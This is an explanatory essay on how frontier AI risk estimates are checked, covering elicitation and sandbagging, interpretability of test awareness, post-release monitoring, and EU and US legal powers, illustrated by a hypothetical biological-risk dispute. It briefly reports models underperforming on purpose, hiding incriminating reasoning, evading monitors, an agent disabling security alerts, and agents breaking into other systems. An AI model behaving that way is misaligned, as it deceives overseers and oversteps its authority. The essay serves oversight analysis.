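The tester needs correct examples, or at least a way to recognise success. That is easy for a programming puzzle but hard for a laboratory procedure too dangerous to carry out. Training may also teach the model a new ability instead of revealing a hidden one. This matters less for a worst-case estimate than for detecting a model that is deliberately underperforming, because a determined attacker could do the same training if the weights were public. If the training rewards success, a model might also avoid ever producing the right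 answer, which would leave nothing to reward.

### Looking inside the model

Examining a model's internal activity can reveal awareness of a test that the model doesn't write down. Suppressing the patterns linked to that awareness gives at least a rough idea of how the model would behave if it didn't suspect a test. The results for Mythos Preview are the best evidence that these methods are useful. But these patterns may also affect other things the model does, so a change in behaviour could have another cause. Anthropic acknowledges that its measurements of awareness are imperfect, and outsiders would need access to the model's internals to make their own.

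Reading the model's written reasoning is much easier, but it may be getting less informative. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include anything incriminating in it. Astra could also do far more than GPT-5.6 Sol without writing out any reasoning.

### Monitoring after release

Once a model is in use, developers can watch what it does, including things that no tester would think of. One of OpenAI's internal agents switched off security alerts because a user had told it not to send messages on Slack, the office chat service, and it took this to include the alerts. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use, inside the company and for outside customers.

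Monitoring comes too late to inform the decision to release a model, and it doesn't cover open-weight models that people run themselves. Astra can also sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when instructed to. Even perfect monitoring would record only what users have tried so far. If nobody with the skill to attempt a biological attack has used the model, months without an incident provide little evidence of how much help it could give.

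## What the law lets a regulator re-examine in AI

Until recently, anyone who wanted to test a closed AI model needed its developer's permission. In August 2026 the European Commission, the European Union's executive, gained the power to test these models without permission. In the US, states mostly require developers to publish their methods and report serious incidents, and federal testing is still voluntary.

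A hypothetical developer plans to release a closed model in Europe and the United States on 22 March. Under its safety framework, the model counts as a serious biological risk if it solves 20% of a set of laboratory problems. In the developer's own tests, the model solves 12%. On 1 March, a nonprofit evaluator with early access reports a score of 31% after training the model further.

Under most of the current rules, the developer makes the original estimate. The exception is a federal executive order under which government agencies measure hacking ability themselves. The rules differ more on who can check:

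| Rules | Who can demand evidence | Who can run a new test | Who pays | What a disagreement can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission | The Commission or its experts | Mainly the Commission | New safeguards, a recall or a fine |
| EU Code of Practice | The Commission, under the Act | Evaluators the developer appoints | Mainly the developer | The developer reconsiders, then decides |
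| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The state, through required reports | Nobody, unless the developer agrees | Nobody | A lawsuit if the developer broke the reporting rules |
| Illinois' SB 315 | An annual auditor | Nobody, unless the developer agrees | The developer pays the auditor | A bad audit if the developer broke its own framework |
| Executive Order 14409 | Nobody | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Mainly the government | A request for early access |

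### The European Commission's power to test a model

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. According to *Article 92*, from the Commission's online guide to the AI Act, the Office may evaluate a model to check that the developer is complying, if the developer's documents don't provide enough information, or to investigate a "systemic risk", roughly a large-scale danger from the most capable models. The Office must first consult a board of member states. It can discuss the developer's internal tests and safeguards with the company before asking for access, but it doesn't have to.

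Article 92 mentions access through a programming interface and to source code. The procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) are much broader. They let the European Commission ask for the model's weights, access to the computers that host it and every level of access that employees have, which amounts to white-box access. With the weights, the Commission's testers could repeat the nonprofit's further training and see whether they also get 31%.

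The Commission may also order the developer to stop recording what the testers do. Otherwise the developer could collect the test questions and prepare its next model for them.

The Commission can have outside experts run the tests. Writing for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) argued in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* that the draft rules were too lenient about experts' ties to developers. The Commission would consider contracts from the previous 12 months, whereas the EU's medicines agency restricts experts who worked in the drug industry within the past three years. Uuk still wanted to allow experts to come straight from AI companies until August 2028, because there are so few qualified candidates.

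The final rules added a declaration of interests and let the Commission dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt, but they do not stop an expert from joining a developer afterwards. They also let the Commission decide how long an evaluation lasts, although Uuk had asked for periods that suit each model's complexity and risk. Uuk had also wanted the Commission to publish summaries of its findings, but the rules don't require this, so the public might never learn whether the Commission believed the 12% figure or the 31% figure.

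If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (the European Commission's *Article 93*). These are formally requests, but a developer that ignores one, or refuses the Commission access to its model, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

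An evaluation would probably come too late to affect the hypothetical release. Suppose the Commission learns of the disagreement on 1 March, takes two weeks to consult the board and request access, and waits another week to get it. If the testing then takes 20 working days, the results arrive around 19 April, four weeks after the model went on sale. Before issuing a fine, the Commission must also give the developer at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

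In urgent cases, the Commission can act faster by issuing an interim order that keeps a model off the market. The order requires a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act. A score of 31% isn't a breach in itself, because the Act sets no numerical limit for biological risk. The Commission would have to argue for a different breach, perhaps that the developer assessed the risk badly by leaving out further training. The developer could reply that outsiders can't retrain a closed model, so its 12% score reflects what a real attacker could get. That reply is reasonable as long as nobody steals the weights and the developer doesn't sell retraining as a service.

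The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and the procedural rules on 10 August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The EU also amended the AI Act that year through the Digital Omnibus package. Before the package passed, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explained that its proposed delay for high-risk AI systems would not directly affect these powers. The Commission's late-July text of Article 92 shows no amendments.

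Enforcement starts only in August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. These include o3, the model OpenAI used as its standard of comparison for gpt-oss.

### The Code of Practice and its two exceptions

Most of the leading developers have also signed a voluntary code that explains how to meet their duties under the Act. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires developers to test their own models and to have independent outside evaluators test them too. The evaluators must not depend on the developer financially. The developer should give them enough time and computing power, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It may not store or analyse their test questions and the model's answers without the evaluators' permission.

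The Code also requires testers to do at least as much to elicit a model's abilities as the attackers they have in mind could, and to use methods that reduce the risk of sandbagging. A developer that made ten quick attempts at each task would fall short if a plausible attacker could make a thousand.

A developer does not need an outside test if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that it has good reason to consider safe. The new model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant "light-weight benchmarks" and must raise no materially different danger. OpenAI made this kind of argument when it compared gpt-oss with o3.

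The exception saves scarce evaluators from testing minor updates, but the developer decides whether it applies, using quick tests that the developer runs itself. A model that underperformed on those tests would also escape the outside evaluation most likely to reveal the underperformance. In the invented case, nobody would have asked the nonprofit for its 31% figure if the model had scored low enough on the quick tests.

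Wallace and colleagues worried that a series of small steps could add up to a dangerous model. The Code offers some protection, because the earlier model used for comparison must have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have gone through the full risk assessment. A model that skipped part of the assessment apparently can't serve as the standard for the next one.

The other exception applies when a developer can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 working days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, but the Code doesn't specify by how much. A developer with a score of 12% and a limit of 20% could decide that the gap was already wide enough to cover the uncertainty.

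Even when outsiders evaluate a model, the developer writes the criteria for acceptable risk and applies them. The developer could read the nonprofit's report, conclude that the extra training was unrealistic and release the model on 22 March. The AI Office could challenge that decision, but the evaluators could not.

### What the AI Office has done since August

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers only when these are insufficient. The dialogues are quicker and friendlier than an evaluation, but outsiders learn little about what the Office has asked for or received.

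The AI Office began sending formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers before the Office, is probably the better source.

The Commission announced on 1 September that more than 30 companies had received requests, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Most of these requests had little to do with worst-case estimates. According to Mondaq, more than 30 companies had to account for their training data and compliance with copyright law. Separate requests to developers of some of the most advanced models covered security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations.

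The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews, reports that the Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. If their formal answers are also insufficient, the Office would have grounds for an evaluation under Article 92.

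Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they go on the market (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 92*). The attack on Hugging Face came mainly from a model of this kind. A regulator with full access to the model on sale may therefore have no access to a stronger one inside the company.

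The Commission does not appear to have announced an Article 92 evaluation yet. It is building secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission may find it harder to recruit staff than to obtain equipment. Before the powers took effect, only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to the headline of Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

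### Frameworks and audits in three US states

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks these rules or makes misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

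Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this design in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They argue that AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in policies that don't work, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. In their view, a state that collects evidence first can write better rules later. They also concede that California needs more capacity for evaluation. One of the report's contributors has since joined Anthropic and another has joined the California office that receives the incident reports, which reflects the shortage of people for this work.

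New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for reporting a safety incident. Neither law lets the state order a new test or block a release. In the invented case, California would receive a published summary by 22 March. If the summary hid the nonprofit's result, the attorney general might sue, and the case could take years. A developer that disclosed the 31% and explained why it disagreed would probably have complied.

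Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance", as Charnock and colleagues quote it. The auditor checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework, which is different from checking whether the company's risk estimate is right.

Suppose the invented developer's framework promises ten attempts at each laboratory problem, a limit of 20% and approval by a safety committee. The auditor finds records of ten attempts, a correctly calculated 12% and the committee's signatures, so the developer passes. Someone re-deriving the estimate would ask whether ten attempts were enough, whether the problems resemble the hard parts of making a weapon, and what happens after further training. The nonprofit got 31% after further training, but a compliance auditor does not need to ask about that. An auditor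 of the invented storage tank could likewise confirm that staff updated the stock records every week as the company manual required, while the records still showed 40 tonnes.

A compliance audit also rewards vague promises. SB 315 makes developers describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the description can be very loose. Charnock and colleagues quote existing company policies, in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind say they use outside evaluations "as appropriate" and OpenAI says it uses them "when available and feasible". An auditor would probably struggle to show that a company had broken such a promise. The auditor could much more easily fail a developer that promised an outside test of every model, even if that developer's models were safer.

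The audits can still catch problems. An auditor might, for example, have found the contractors whom Anthropic's biological filters didn't cover. But an annual audit could come many months after the invented model's release, so it wouldn't help with the dispute in March.

California has also tried using a lawsuit to check a developer after harm has occurred. In November 2026 it sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times. A court can order a company to hand over internal records, which might reveal more than the investigators learned in their six days at OpenAI. But California sued four months after the attack, and a similar lawsuit over a biological weapon would come after people had died.

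### The federal cyber tests

Under Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, national security officials build classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyber attacks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). A model that reaches a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to such a model before they release it to their first "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

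Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House completed the testing framework by its August deadline. Developers can decline to take part.

The order would not help with the hypothetical model, because the dispute is about biology. CAISI could run a biological test under its voluntary agreement with the developer, possibly within days, but could not stop the release. If the dispute were about hacking, the federal government, unlike California and Illinois, would at least have its own measurement.

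The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, sets the threshold and decides which models have reached it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It proposes using government-funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory as assessors, because they don't depend on developers for money. The centres would provide a second technical opinion, but their sponsor is the Defense Department, which includes the agency, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the government.

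While officials were still considering the order, Hatheway (2026) objected more broadly in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a review with no consequences isn't meaningful oversight, and that companies should not help design the review of their own products. The point about consequences is a little too strong. Anthropic chose to hold back Mythos because of its hacking abilities, so a convincing government result might persuade another developer to delay a release. But as Hatheway pointed out, public safety then depends on which executives are in charge.

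### Two proposals from Anthropic and the burden of proof

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a license. The bill would also override some state laws, though The Next Web reported that Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress.

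A month later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined stricter legislation in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

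Amodei's outline would require an outside test of the invented model, and evaluators inside the company might learn of the 31% the same day. They could also read the transcripts to find out why the scores differ. Under the leaked bill, the government would have to gather its evidence and go to court in the three weeks before the release.

It would probably lose. Suppose officials first put the chance that the model is really over the threshold at 20%. The nonprofit's method flags 90% of the models that are over it and wrongly flags 10% of those that aren't. After the bad result, the chance is

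$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 0.69$$

The model is now more likely than not to be over its limit, but that only means it could help an attacker. If there is a 1% chance that somebody uses that help to cause a catastrophe within a year, the overall risk is about 0.7%. Many people would think that far too high for a commercial product, but no government lawyer could honestly call the catastrophe imminent.

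If the developer had to prove its case, as a reactor operator must before the NRC grants a license, it would have to explain the 31% before it could sell the model. With the same two scores and the same uncertainty, a licensing rule would stop a release that the leaked bill would allow. EU law falls between the two, since the Commission must act first but needs only a substantiated concern to ask for safeguards.

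There are good reasons to make the government prove something. Tests can be wrong, and scores can shift for no stated reason, as CAISI's cyber score for GLM-5.2 did. A false alarm could cost a developer months of sales. Court review would also make it harder for an administration to block a company for political reasons, especially if the evidence is classified. These reasons mainly support letting a judge review the decision. They don't require a standard as high as imminent catastrophe, which evidence from pre-release tests could hardly ever meet.

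Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which is when an industry shapes its own regulation to suit itself. A large developer can easily afford risk assessments and resident evaluators, but a new competitor might not be able to. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, which could show that the danger is real or that the leading companies all want less competition.

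Supporters can answer that the plan covers only the leading labs and would let the government stop those labs' training runs, which companies seeking capture don't usually ask for. The charge of regulatory capture fits the leaked bill better, since that bill would have set a standard of proof the government could rarely meet and removed some state laws. Congress could reduce the worry by having an agency, rather than the companies, write the tests and limits.
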